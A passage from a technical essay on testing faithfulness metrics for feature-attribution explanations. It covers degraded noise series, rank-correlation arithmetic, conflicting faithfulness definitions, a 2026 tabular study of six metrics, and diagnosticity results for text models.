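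The reason can be seen in a model with one feature, where Integrated Gradients returns the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, whatever happens in between. If the output is 0 at the baseline and 3 at the input, the score is 3 whether the output is rising or falling at the input, so the score can't be used to determine whether a slightly higher value would raise the output. The theorem concerns the worst case over a large class of models, so it does not show that Integrated Gradients fails on any particular network, although Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. The score of 3 does correctly measure how much the output would drop if the feature went back to its baseline value. Whether r is positive can therefore depend on the definition of "true importance".

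### Order on average and order in a single draw

The formula describes the average over many draws of noise. In any single draw, the noise will correlate slightly with the true importances by chance, and this can outweigh the expected loss of correlation. The risk is greatest at the first step, because the 20% level keeps 97% of the reference's correlation. For r = 0.5 and equal spreads, the 20% level correlates better with the true importances than the reference does in about 38% of draws for a sentence of 20 words, and in about 1% for a picture of 1,024 pixels. A metric that disagrees with the constructed order on one short sentence may therefore be ranking the levels correctly.

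Averaging over a dataset largely removes this problem. SST2 has 872 test sentences. If each had 20 words, the expected loss at the first step would be about nine times its standard error, so the order of the averages would be reliable. The reference also only needs to be good on average. Suppose r is 0.6 for 60% of the inputs and −0.3 for the other 40%. The mean is 0.24, so the constructed order is correct for the dataset as a whole but backwards for 40% of the inputs.

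### The arithmetic of six levels

With six levels and no ties, the Spearman correlation simplifies to

ρ = 1 − D/35,

where D is the sum of the squared rank differences. Two other measures look at the 15 pairs that six levels form. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, and Kendall's tau is that share minus the share in the wrong order.

| Mistake | D | Spearman | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy |
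|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Two neighbours swapped | 2 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 93% |
| One level moved two places | 6 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 87% |
| Three separate pairs of neighbours swapped | 6 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Reference ranked last, the rest in order | 30 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Cleanest and noisiest levels exchanged | 50 | −0.43 | −0.20 | 40% |
| Complete reversal | 70 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0% |

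Unlike Spearman correlation, the pairwise measures count every wrong pair equally, however far apart the two noise levels are. Pairwise accuracy is the easiest to interpret, since random guessing gives 50%.

None of the three accounts for where a mistake occurs. Moving one level two places gives a Spearman correlation of 0.83, whether it shuffles the three cleanest levels or the three noisiest. The difference matters a lot in practice, because a developer choosing between two decent explanations needs a metric that can order the 0%, 20% and 40% levels, and will hardly care if it confuses 60%, 80% and 100%. But the cleanest levels are also the closest in true quality, so mistakes among them are easier to make. Listing the accuracy for each of the 15 pairs of levels would show which mistakes a metric makes.

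Six levels can be ordered in 720 ways, so a metric that ordered them at random would get a perfect score once in 720 tries. It would reach a correlation of at least 0.94 in 6 of the 720 orders and at least 0.83 in 21 of them, or 2.9%. These odds overstate the evidence from a perfect score, because random ordering is an unrealistic alternative. The levels lie along a single path from the reference to noise, and most quantities computed from them change steadily along it. A metric that depends on any of these quantities will tend to rank the levels either perfectly or perfectly backwards. For example, ROAR had a correlation of 0.99 with GradCAM on CIFAR-100, where the ideal was −1. Random ordering would almost never produce a reversal that close to perfect. If the right order and its reverse are the two realistic outcomes, the chance of getting a single perfect score by luck is closer to one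 in two than to one in 720.

### Sparsity levels, ties and perfect scores

The 19 sparsity levels in the F-Fidelity experiments are not independent tests. The top 55% of an attribution contains the top 50%, and the model and test inputs are the same at every level, so a metric that gets the order right at 50% will very probably get it right at 55%. Testing new models, references and draws of noise would add much more evidence than testing more sparsity levels.

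Averaging over sparsity levels can also hide how a metric fails. A metric that recovers the order perfectly at 17 sparsity levels and reverses it at two averages 0.79, about the same as one that puts one noise level two places out of order at nearly every sparsity level.

Ties can also make the Spearman correlation undefined, because it divides by the spread of each ranking, which is zero if all six levels get the same score. Zheng and colleagues therefore print a dash for the micro correlations of plain Fidelity and ROAR on Boiler. The dash is accurate, but it omits the metric's results at the other sparsity levels. Leaving out only the undefined sparsity levels would overstate the metric's performance, because those are the levels where it failed. Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem if each tie counts as half a correct answer, so that a metric with constant scores gets 50%.

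Partial ties leave the correlation defined but can inflate it. A metric that gives the three cleanest levels the same score and orders the rest correctly has a correlation of 0.94, the same as that of a metric whose only error is swapping two adjacent levels. A metric that gives the first five levels the same score and separates only pure noise from the rest still has a correlation of 0.65.

When every metric gets a perfect score, as in the macro results for LeRF on pictures and for BoolQ, the scores are little help in choosing between metrics. The noise levels may have been too easy to tell apart. A large test set can also produce a perfect order from differences far too small to detect on a single question. BoolQ has 3,270 test questions, which may explain the perfect scores even for the weak LSTM.

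### Disorder on single inputs

Suppose that a metric scores the cleaner of two explanations higher on 55% of the inputs and the noisier one higher on 45%, always by the same margin. Over 10,000 inputs, the average difference is about ten times its standard error, so the metric is practically certain to order the two noise levels correctly for the dataset, even though it does only slightly better than chance on a single input.

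*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), an early study of metrics for picture explanations, compared four explainers and an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network. The study used the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 to test whether each metric ranked the five methods the same way from one picture to the next. It measured this consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every picture gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

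The highest alpha for any version of any metric was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, which the metrics ranked more consistently than the real explainers. Yet the average scores had very narrow confidence intervals because there were so many pictures, and a reader who saw only the averages would have thought the rankings were reliable.

Low values of alpha could simply mean that different explainers really are better on different pictures. A degraded series mostly rules this out. If the reference is good, the constructed order should hold for nearly every picture of 1,024 pixels, so an evaluator could compute the correlation for each picture and report the distribution. Zheng and colleagues show a case study of one picture but no such distribution. Plain Fidelity suits this task badly because, at a given sparsity level, it can only be −1, 0 or 1 on a single input, so many noise levels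 will tie. A metric that uses the model's probabilities, or one that averages over random deletions, takes more finely spaced values.

### What else noise changes

Even if a metric reproduced the constructed order perfectly on every input, that would not show that it measures faithfulness. "Functional faithfulness" achieves this without testing which elements matter. It measures how close the sum of an explanation's scores comes to the total that completeness requires. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists it among several ways to score an explanation and points out that explainers with completeness built in pass trivially.

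In the film example, the reference scores for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" add up to 1.00, and the noise values used for blending add up to 2.30. If the correct total is 1.00, this metric's error at noise share t is 1.30t, or 0, 0.26, 0.52, 0.78, 1.04 and 1.30 at the six levels. The metric therefore puts the degraded series in perfect order, and it will do so for any input unless the noise happens to have the correct total. But swapping the reference scores of "a" and "gorgeous" leaves the total unchanged, so the metric would also give a perfect score to an explanation in which "a" is the most important word in the phrase.

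Noise also makes a picture's attribution rougher and more scattered, which can directly affect its score under removal metrics. Song and colleagues found that blurring alone usually improved an attribution's score under ROAR and ROAD. Tomsett and colleagues found that the edge detector got one of the two best LeRF scores, ahead of SHAP. They suggest this is because it gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour destroys little information. A series made from such an edge map might well receive a perfect LeRF correlation, although the reference contains no information about the network. The map could still be positively related to the truth if the network happens to rely on edges. The perfect LeRF results on pictures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

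The most direct way to get a meaningless pass is to use the metric itself to choose the reference. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents an explainer that optimises deletion and insertion curves, and compares it with other explainers using the same kind of curves. A deletion curve is a MoRF curve, and an insertion curve starts from a blank input and restores the most important elements first. If an evaluator used the best possible attribution under such a metric as the reference, the clean version would score at least as high as every noisy version, whether or not the curves measure faithfulness.

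### Score differences and different explainers

A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Squaring a set of positive scores or taking their logarithms leaves the correlation unchanged, so a perfect correlation gives no reason to think that a difference of 0.2 means twice as much as a difference of 0.1. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, give an example from their own metric, which rebuilds a model's predictions from an explanation and measures their accuracy. The score falls steadily with noise for all four explainers they tested. But when they shuffled the values within each explanation, the score fell by 1.45 for ALE, which describes each feature's effect as a curve, and by only 0.76 for LIME, which fits a simple model around each input. They attribute the gap to the small scale of LIME's values, which keeps even a wrong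 explanation's predictions close to the average and so lowers the score less.

A correct order within one explainer's series also does not show that the metric can rank different explainers, which is what most people want it for. All levels of a series come from the same explainer, so a bias for or against that explainer's style affects them all and largely cancels out. For example, if explainer A has a true faithfulness of 0.8 and explainer B 0.6, an otherwise accurate metric that adds 0.3 to all of B's scores will order each series perfectly and still rank B above A. F-Fidelity's perfect correlation for the GradCAM series on Tiny-ImageNet therefore does little to support its ranking of GradCAM above Saliency Map.

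Biases of this kind exist even for the simplest models. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) analyse a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one feature has value 0.1 and weight 3, and another has value 2 and weight 1. If the evaluator sets a feature to zero, the output changes by value times weight, which is 0.3 for the first feature and 2 for the second. If the evaluator adds random noise instead, the change depends only on the weight, so the first feature matters more. Picard and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients is among the best-scoring explainers with zeros, while Saliency Map and SmoothGrad score best with noise. An evaluator who uses Integrated Gradients as the reference and zeros for the deletions has therefore picked a pair that tends to agree anyway.

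When Picard and colleagues used the deletion curve to rank more than 15 explainers on a large image network, the rankings also changed with the replacement value. The insertion curve gave steadier rankings, but most of the score came from steps where the image was still far from anything in the training data. Checking whether a metric ranks explainers correctly requires cases where the right answer is known, such as models simple enough to have an exact explanation.

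### One order for several definitions

Both of Picard and colleagues' answers are correct for a linear model, because setting a feature to zero and adding noise to it test different things. This casts doubt on the constructed order, which assumes that there is one true ranking for every metric to recover. Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if they rank some pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

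The proof uses a model with four features that can each be on or off. The model's score is 20 with all four on, and switching off one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The proof compares three attributions using infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The last two metrics use only the two top-ranked features.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
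|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions is the best by one criterion. The criteria conflict because the score depends on combinations of features. No feature produces any score on its own, and features 1 and 2 together produce only 1 point out of 20.

If the first attribution is the reference of a degraded series, the constructed order is exactly right for infidelity, because the reference has an infidelity of 0 and a blend with noise share t has t² times the infidelity of the noise. But the reference is worse than pure noise on sufficiency. Its top two features keep 1 point, whereas the table implies that three of the other five pairs keep 5, 6 and 7 points. Even if the remaining two pairs kept nothing, a random pair would keep about 3.2 points on average.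 A sufficiency metric that ranked the noisiest level above the reference would therefore be working correctly, but the test would count this as a failure.

This suggests another possible reason for the odd results with GradCAM on CIFAR-100, where the LeRF correlations were perfect and the MoRF correlations were not. Fid⁻ is a form of sufficiency, and Fid⁺ is a form of comprehensiveness. If the region a heat map marks is enough for the network to reach its answer, but so is the rest of the picture, the heat map is a good reference for sufficiency but a mediocre one for comprehensiveness. That could explain F-Fidelity's weak MoRF correlation more easily than ROAR's almost exact reversal.

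The conflict can matter outside toy models. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed selecting them by Shapley values. These divide the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved applicant among the factors, averaging each factor's effect over all the orders in which the factors could change. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the risk score by 4 points, but only if both are present, while two other factors act independently:

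| Factor | Shapley value | Improvement if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and credit inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. The correlation between the two columns is −0.75. The Shapley values are a perfect reference if the notice is meant to show how much each factor contributed to the rejection, and adding noise makes them worse. But if the notice is meant to show which single correction would help most, they are an inverted reference, and noise improves them on average.

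Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that single corrections are the right standard. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so this standard would attribute the penalty to neither. The choice of standard depends on what the explanation is for, so anyone evaluating a degraded series should state which definition of faithfulness the constructed order represents and test only metrics that use that definition. One order can serve several definitions if the reference is positively related to the truth under each of them. This is easiest to arrange when features contribute separately, because a list of their contributions is then the best attribution by all three criteria, but features in a neural network usually interact.

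## Noise and shuffling on tabular data: a 2026 test of six metrics

A test that damages explanations only with noise can miss a serious fault in a metric. In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer tested six metrics on tabular data, damaging explanations either with noise or by shuffling their values. The infidelity metric scored the noisy explanations as worse in about 87% of comparisons, but it scored the shuffled explanation as better than the intact one about two times in three.

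### From explanations to predictions

One of the six metrics is their own, which rebuilds the model's predictions from an explanation and scores their accuracy. Selbæk and Hammer apply it to four explainers, whose output they first turn into one curve per feature:

- Partial dependence (PDP) sets a feature to the same value in 300 rows, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for 25 values gives the curve.
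- Accumulated local effects (ALE) splits the feature's range into 20 intervals. For the rows in each interval, it averages how much the prediction changes from one end of the interval to the other, and then adds up these changes.
- SHAP gives every feature in every row a Shapley value. Selbæk and Hammer plot these against the feature's value, average them in 20 bins and join the averages with straight lines.
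- LIME fits a linear model around each row. They multiply each slope by the distance between the row's value and the feature's mean, which gives a contribution, and then bin the contributions as for SHAP.

The predictor adds up the curves:

g(x) = α₀ + c₁(x₁) + … + c_p(x_p)

Here c_j is the curve for feature j, and α₀ sets the average level. Nothing else is fitted, because a flexible learner could pick up patterns that the explanation does not contain. The score is

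R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²

where f(x) is the model's prediction, f̄ is its mean, and the sums run over rows that played no part in making the explanation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always predicting the mean scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

The experiments used 13 datasets with 270 to 8,192 rows, four types of model (random forests, gradient boosting, small neural networks and support vector machines) and 20 random splits of each dataset. The average R² of the intact explanations ranged from 0.54 for LIME to 0.80 for SHAP. An explanation that predicts a model on new data must contain information about it, so these scores give some assurance that the references were good, which the F-Fidelity experiments lack. But the scores are averages, and Selbæk and Hammer excluded one further dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on one of its models that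 it dominated the pooled results. When the intact explanation is that poor, the constructed order might well be wrong.

### Damaging the curves

Each curve consists of values at a series of points, and its amplitude is the standard deviation of those values. Selbæk and Hammer add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ times the amplitude, where σ is 0.5, 1 or 2. Scaling the noise this way damages features with large and small effects in the same proportion. They also make a permuted explanation, which keeps all the values of each curve but shuffles them among its points. Here is an invented curve for the effect of alcohol content on a wine's predicted rating:

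| Alcohol | Intact | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | Permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 10% | −0.20 | −0.37 | −0.54 | −0.88 | −0.40 |
| 11% | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 12% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 13% | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.15 | −0.11 | −0.20 |

The constructed order runs from left to right. The permuted curve has the correct range of effects, but it no longer shows that the rating rises with alcohol content.

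The test degrades the explanations and leaves the data alone, because noise in the data would change which explanation is correct. If the alcohol readings became unreliable, for instance, a model trained on them might rely more on acidity. An explanation that gave alcohol less weight would then be more faithful, and the test would penalise a metric for correctly preferring it. Damaging only the explanation keeps the model and the data the same, so the intact explanation remains a fixed standard.

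### The five established metrics

Infidelity and max-sensitivity come from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness correlation and complexity. The measure of sparseness is from Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. With φ for the attribution and f for the model's output, the definitions are:

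| Metric | Definition | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | correlation, over random groups S of features, between Σφᵢ for i in S and the drop in f when S is set to a baseline | high |
| Infidelity | average of (I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² over random changes I to the input | low |
| Max-sensitivity | largest distance between φ(y) and φ(x) for inputs y within a radius r of x | low |
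| Complexity | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of feature i in the sum of absolute scores | low |
| Sparseness | Gini index of the absolute scores: 0 if all are equal, near 1 if one feature has everything | high |

For faithfulness correlation, Selbæk and Hammer used 50 random groups, each containing 30% of the features, and replaced the features in each group with their training means. For infidelity, they drew 50 Gaussian perturbations with a standard deviation 0.2 times that of each feature. For max-sensitivity, they used 20 perturbations within a radius of 0.1 standard deviations. They computed all five metrics on the same 200 held-out rows.

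### Results

For every dataset, model, split and explainer, Selbæk and Hammer checked whether each metric scored the intact explanation above each damaged one. The table gives the share of comparisons in which it did, averaged over the 13 datasets. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Metric | Mean | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | Permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.980 | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
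| R² of the rebuilt predictions | 0.967 | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.346 | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.324 | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

The top two metrics do not differ significantly (p = 0.371), and Selbæk and Hammer do not claim that their metric is better than faithfulness correlation. The low scores have different causes, and at least one high score is misleading.

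### Why infidelity preferred the permuted curves

Selbæk and Hammer point out that shuffling keeps the sizes of the attributions, and they argue that infidelity mainly tests size because it makes only small changes to the input. That would explain a score of about 0.5, which is expected when a metric can't distinguish the two versions, but not the actual score of 0.347, which means infidelity rated the shuffled version as better.

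A likely cause is that the changes to the input did not suit the type of attribution. Infidelity multiplies each feature's score by the change in that feature, which makes sense if the score is a slope, meaning how much the output rises per unit of the feature. The curves give contributions, meaning how much the feature's current value has added to the output. Yeh and colleagues say the two types should be compared separately. For contributions, the term for the change, *I*, should be 1 if a feature is replaced by its baseline and 0 if it is left alone. The *Metrics* documentation for Captum, a software library that includes infidelity, has the same rule. Selbæk and Hammer used Gaussian changes and do not describe converting the curves back into slopes.

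A model with one feature shows what can go wrong. Let its output be 2x, where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The slope is 2 everywhere, and the correct contribution is 2x. With Gaussian changes of standard deviation 0.2, the infidelity of a score φ is 0.04(φ − 2)², so even the correct contributions are compared with the wrong target. With binary changes, it is (φ − 2x)². These are the approximate averages over all rows:

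| Attribution | Infidelity, Gaussian changes | Infidelity, binary changes |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.32 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| σ = 1 | 0.43 | 2.67 |
| σ = 2 | 0.75 | 10.67 |
| Permuted | 0.27 | 6.67 |
| Zero everywhere | 0.16 | 4.00 |

As in the experiment, infidelity in the Gaussian column worsens as noise grows, but is better for the permuted curve than for the intact one. Since the correct contributions are unrelated to the slope on average, only their size matters, and smaller is better. The permuted curve gives smaller contributions because most rows fall between two of its points. A straight line between two shuffled values averages highs with lows, which reduces the mean square by about a third. An attribution of zero everywhere does best, although the feature completely determines the output. With binary changes, the intact curve is clearly the best.

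Selbæk and Hammer write that they took their settings from the original papers. But Yeh and colleagues also multiplied each explanation by the constant that gave it the lowest infidelity, so that its overall size would not affect the comparison. Captum offers a similar correction, which is off by default, and Selbæk and Hammer do not mention using one. One drawback is that the best constant can be negative, so an explanation with every sign reversed would score as well as the original.

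Infidelity did well in a small experiment that suited it better. Yeh and colleagues trained one model to recognise birds and frogs from the picture and another to do so from only the caption. They then showed 16 people explanations from four explainers and asked which half of the input the model relied on. People answered correctly 88% of the time with the explainer that had the lowest infidelity, and between 47% and 53% of the time with the other three. The setting favoured that explainer, which was built to minimise infidelity when either half is removed, but the people's answers were an independent check.

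Selbæk and Hammer argue that a metric which ranks a permuted explanation above an intact one is not measuring faithfulness. Their result supports this conclusion for infidelity as they configured it, but not for infidelity in general. Faithfulness correlation had an easier task because it replaces features with their means, which suits explanations expressed as contributions, and because a correlation ignores overall size. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) likewise suggests that agreement can rise when an explainer and a metric change the input in similar ways.

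### Max-sensitivity detects roughness

Max-sensitivity scored 0.958, and Selbæk and Hammer count it among the metrics that track the order reliably. But it measures only how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and never compares the explanation with the model's output. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation, with the same scores for every input, is the best possible one by this measure.

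Max-sensitivity did well because both kinds of damage make smooth curves jagged. In a straight-line curve with 25 evenly spaced points, neighbouring values differ by 0.14 amplitudes. The typical difference rises to about 0.7 with noise at σ = 0.5 and about 1.4 after shuffling, so the intact explanation is easy to identify by its smoothness alone. If the damage had replaced every curve with a constant, max-sensitivity would have scored the damaged version better. Yeh and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they smoothed explanations of a handwritten-digit classifier. As the smoothing increased, infidelity first improved and then got worse, while sensitivity kept improving.

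Another experiment by Selbæk and Hammer supports this reading. They ranked the four explainers for the same model and data by each metric, then correlated these rankings with those from R². The average correlation was 0.035 for max-sensitivity, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.452 for faithfulness correlation. Infidelity reached 0.433, even though it failed on the permuted curves. A high score on the degraded series was therefore a poor predictor of whether a metric would rank different explainers as R² did.

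### Complexity and sparseness measure concentration

Complexity and sparseness do not use the model's output either. They measure how concentrated an attribution is, on the view that people find short explanations easier to understand. Bhatt and colleagues say an explanation that spreads importance evenly over all features is complex "even if it is faithful". Chalasani and colleagues used the Gini index to compare the conciseness of explanations from differently trained models. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) puts complexity and faithfulness in separate categories.

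Complexity and sparseness have little to do with faithfulness, as the film example from the first section shows. The reference scores for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" have a complexity of 1.25 and a sparseness of 0.44. Swapping the scores of "a" and "gorgeous" changes neither number. An attribution that gives all the importance to "a" has a complexity of 0 and a sparseness of 0.80, the best possible values for five words.

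This explains why the two metrics are unreliable, but not why they usually gave the damaged version a better score. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that noise inflates one feature or another by chance. For example, if two features each contribute 1, the complexity is 0.69. If noise changes the contributions to 1.5 and 0.5, the complexity falls to 0.56, which counts as an improvement.

But the direction depends on how the noise is made. In the earlier film example, blending the scores with 40% noise gave the words similar scores and raised the complexity from 1.25 to 1.60, while pure noise had a complexity of 1.40. Complexity would correctly rank the reference above both damaged versions in that series. The results differ because the blended noise had the same scale for every word and lifted the unimportant ones, whereas Selbæk and Hammer scale the noise to each feature's effect. Complexity can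 thus pass one test and fail another without measuring faithfulness in either.

Their explanation also doesn't cover the permuted curves, where both metrics did even worse than with noise. One possibility, which the experiment does not test, is that related features tend to have extreme values in the same rows, so their intact contributions are large together. Shuffling each curve separately would separate them, leaving fewer large contributions in each row.

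### Comparisons the test leaves out

The five versions of an explanation form ten pairs, but the test uses only the four that include the intact version. A metric that gave the intact explanation a 1 and every damaged version a 0 would score perfectly, even though it could not tell mild damage from severe. The accuracy of faithfulness correlation, R² and infidelity rises with the noise, which is some indirect evidence that these metrics also score severe damage worse than mild damage. The accuracy of max-sensitivity hardly changes, so there is no such evidence for that metric.

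It is also unclear whether the permuted explanation belongs at the bottom of the order. Selbæk and Hammer do not report the R² at σ = 2 as a number, but two of their other results allow an estimate. When they replaced the partial dependence curves with pure noise of the same amplitude, R² was −0.617. This is roughly the penalty for noise at σ = 1, and it grows with the square of σ. At σ = 2, the score should therefore be about 0.702 − 4 × 0.617 = −1.77. The same calculation works for the other explainers:

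| Explainer | R², intact | R², permuted | R² at σ = 2 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | 0.70 | −0.65 | −1.77 |
| ALE | 0.71 | −0.74 | −2.06 |
| SHAP | 0.80 | −0.42 | −0.72 |
| LIME | 0.54 | −0.22 | −0.24 |

By the paper's own metric, the noisiest version is worse than the shuffled one for all four explainers, although the gap for LIME is negligible. Correlation reverses that order, because a curve with noise at σ = 2 still correlates at about 0.45 with the intact curve, while a shuffled curve correlates at about zero. Which version is worse depends on whether faithfulness means getting the size of the effects right or only their pattern. This ambiguity doesn't affect the published accuracies, which never compare the two damaged versions with each other, but it would affect a rank correlation over all five levels.

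The shuffling is also limited to one curve at a time. It never gives the curve for alcohol to acidity, so a feature with a large effect keeps a large effect. The noise is scaled to each curve, so it largely preserves this too. The test therefore gives little evidence of whether a metric would detect importance assigned to the wrong feature, which is the most obvious error an attribution can make. For a feature with only two values, half of all shuffles change nothing. In the Boston house-price dataset, 45% of the columns have only two values.

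Selbæk and Hammer caution that their test is inherently closer to three of the six metrics than to the others, because it damages the curves and those three use attributions derived from the curves. Damaging the attributions before smoothing them into curves might rank the metrics differently. For LIME, they compute 300 explanations and sort them into 20 bins, or about 15 per bin. Averaging 15 independent draws of noise reduces its standard deviation by a factor of nearly four, so noise of two amplitudes would shrink to about half an amplitude in the finished curve. Their own metric would then score only mildly damaged curves, while a metric that used the raw attributions would score them with the full noise.

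## Earlier tests with only two levels of quality: diagnosticity and MetaQuantus

Before the F-Fidelity experiments used six levels of quality, two well-known tests of metrics used only two. Diagnosticity (2022) measures how often a metric scores a real explainer's output above random numbers. MetaQuantus (2023) checks whether a metric's scores stay about the same when the input or the model changes slightly and shift when it changes severely. A metric can do well on both tests and still fail to distinguish a good explanation from a mediocre one.

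### Six metrics for text

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares six faithfulness metrics to find out which to trust, because metrics can disagree. For the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", one metric ranked LIME best of four explainers and another ranked it worst. All six work by removing words and running the model again.

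Two of the six are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, here averaged over several sparsity levels. If p(·) is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, then

comprehensiveness = (1/5) Σ_q [ p(x) − p(x without its top q% of words) ]

sufficiency = (1/5) Σ_q [ p(x) − p(only the top q% of words in x) ]

where q is 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. A faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness metric by the comparisons it makes, how it assesses each one and how it combines the results. In those terms, comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ only in the comparisons.

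The two decision-flip metrics use the model's answer instead of its probability. "Most informative token" is 1 if removing the top-ranked word changes the answer and 0 if it does not. "Fraction of tokens" is the smallest share of top-ranked words whose removal changes the answer, or 1 if the answer never changes. In the toy model from the first section, "gorgeous" and "seductive" are worth 2 points each and "witty" 1, and the answer is "positive" from 2 points upwards. These are the scores for a correct ranking and its exact reverse:

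| Ranking | Most informative token (higher is better) | Fraction of tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| gorgeous, seductive, witty, movie, a | 0 | 0.4 |
| a, movie, witty, seductive, gorgeous | 0 | 1.0 |

Removing any single word leaves at least 3 points, so the first metric cannot distinguish the best ranking from the worst. The second can, but it fails on a phrase like "a dull movie", which has 0 points. The answer stays negative whatever the evaluator removes, so every explanation gets a 1. Chan and colleagues point out that real models also have this problem, because a model's answer is less likely to flip if the model gives the same answer to an empty text.

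The last two metrics are correlations. One removes each word separately and checks whether the probability falls most for the words with the highest scores. The other, monotonicity, adds words back from least to most important and correlates their scores with the rising probability. This is less strict than the all-or-nothing monotonicity in *DocXEval*.

### Diagnosticity and its error bound

Chan and colleagues define the diagnosticity of a metric F as

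D(F) = P(F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v)

where u and v are two explanations of the same output. To estimate it, one collects pairs and counts how often the metric scores the better explanation higher. But nobody can be certain which explanation is better, so Chan and colleagues require only that u is more faithful with a probability above 1 − ε. They prove that this changes the result by less than ε.

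The proof takes two lines. Let δ be the probability that a pair is in the wrong order, which is less than ε, and let w be the probability that F scores u above v in such a pair. Then

measured diagnosticity = (1 − δ)·D(F) + δ·w

measured diagnosticity − D(F) = δ·(w − D(F)).

Since w and D(F) both lie between 0 and 1, the difference cannot exceed δ. If 5% of the pairs are in the wrong order and the metric scores u higher in 75% of all pairs, its true diagnosticity is between 70% and 80%.

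The first line implicitly assumes that the correctly ordered pairs in the sample are as hard to judge as pairs in general. It uses D(F) for the metric's success rate on those sampled pairs, although D(F) is defined over every pair in which one explanation is more faithful. The bound therefore accounts for pairs in the wrong order, but not for kinds of pairs that the sample leaves out.

### Real explanations against random scores

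For each pair, Chan and colleagues randomly chose a text and one of six explainers. The explainers were LIME, two versions each of Saliency Map and Integrated Gradients, and Word Omission, which scores a word by how much the probability falls without it. The chosen explainer's explanation of the model's output was u, and v gave every word a random score between 0 and 1. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models. The datasets were SST, IMDB (longer film reviews) and AG News (news articles on four topics). The models were BERT, a transformer trained on a large body of text, and a small CNN.

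The table gives the diagnosticity in percent, first for BERT and then for the CNN. The last column gives the average number of model runs needed to score one explanation.

| Metric | SST | IMDB | AG News | Average | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 75.4 / 71.4 | 80.4 / 73.5 | 74.2 / 81.7 | 76.7 / 75.5 | 5.0 |
| Sufficiency | 71.0 / 71.5 | 79.3 / 75.9 | 70.4 / 78.0 | 73.6 / 75.1 | 5.0 |
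| Monotonicity | 75.9 / 72.4 | 75.8 / 77.1 | 68.3 / 75.1 | 73.3 / 74.9 | 87.1 |
| Correlation | 65.5 / 72.2 | 68.1 / 68.9 | 67.2 / 71.8 | 66.9 / 71.0 | 87.1 |
| Fraction of tokens | 65.2 / 63.8 | 72.0 / 70.7 | 65.7 / 57.6 | 67.6 / 64.0 | 39.4 |
| Most informative token | 14.8 / 17.3 | 6.1 / 9.3 | 3.3 / 4.8 | 8.1 / 10.5 | 1.0 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency as much for their low computation as for their diagnosticity. Monotonicity is nearly as diagnostic but needs one model run per word, or 193 for an average IMDB review. On the CNN, the averages of the top three metrics are within 0.7 percentage points of each other, too close to rank them with confidence.

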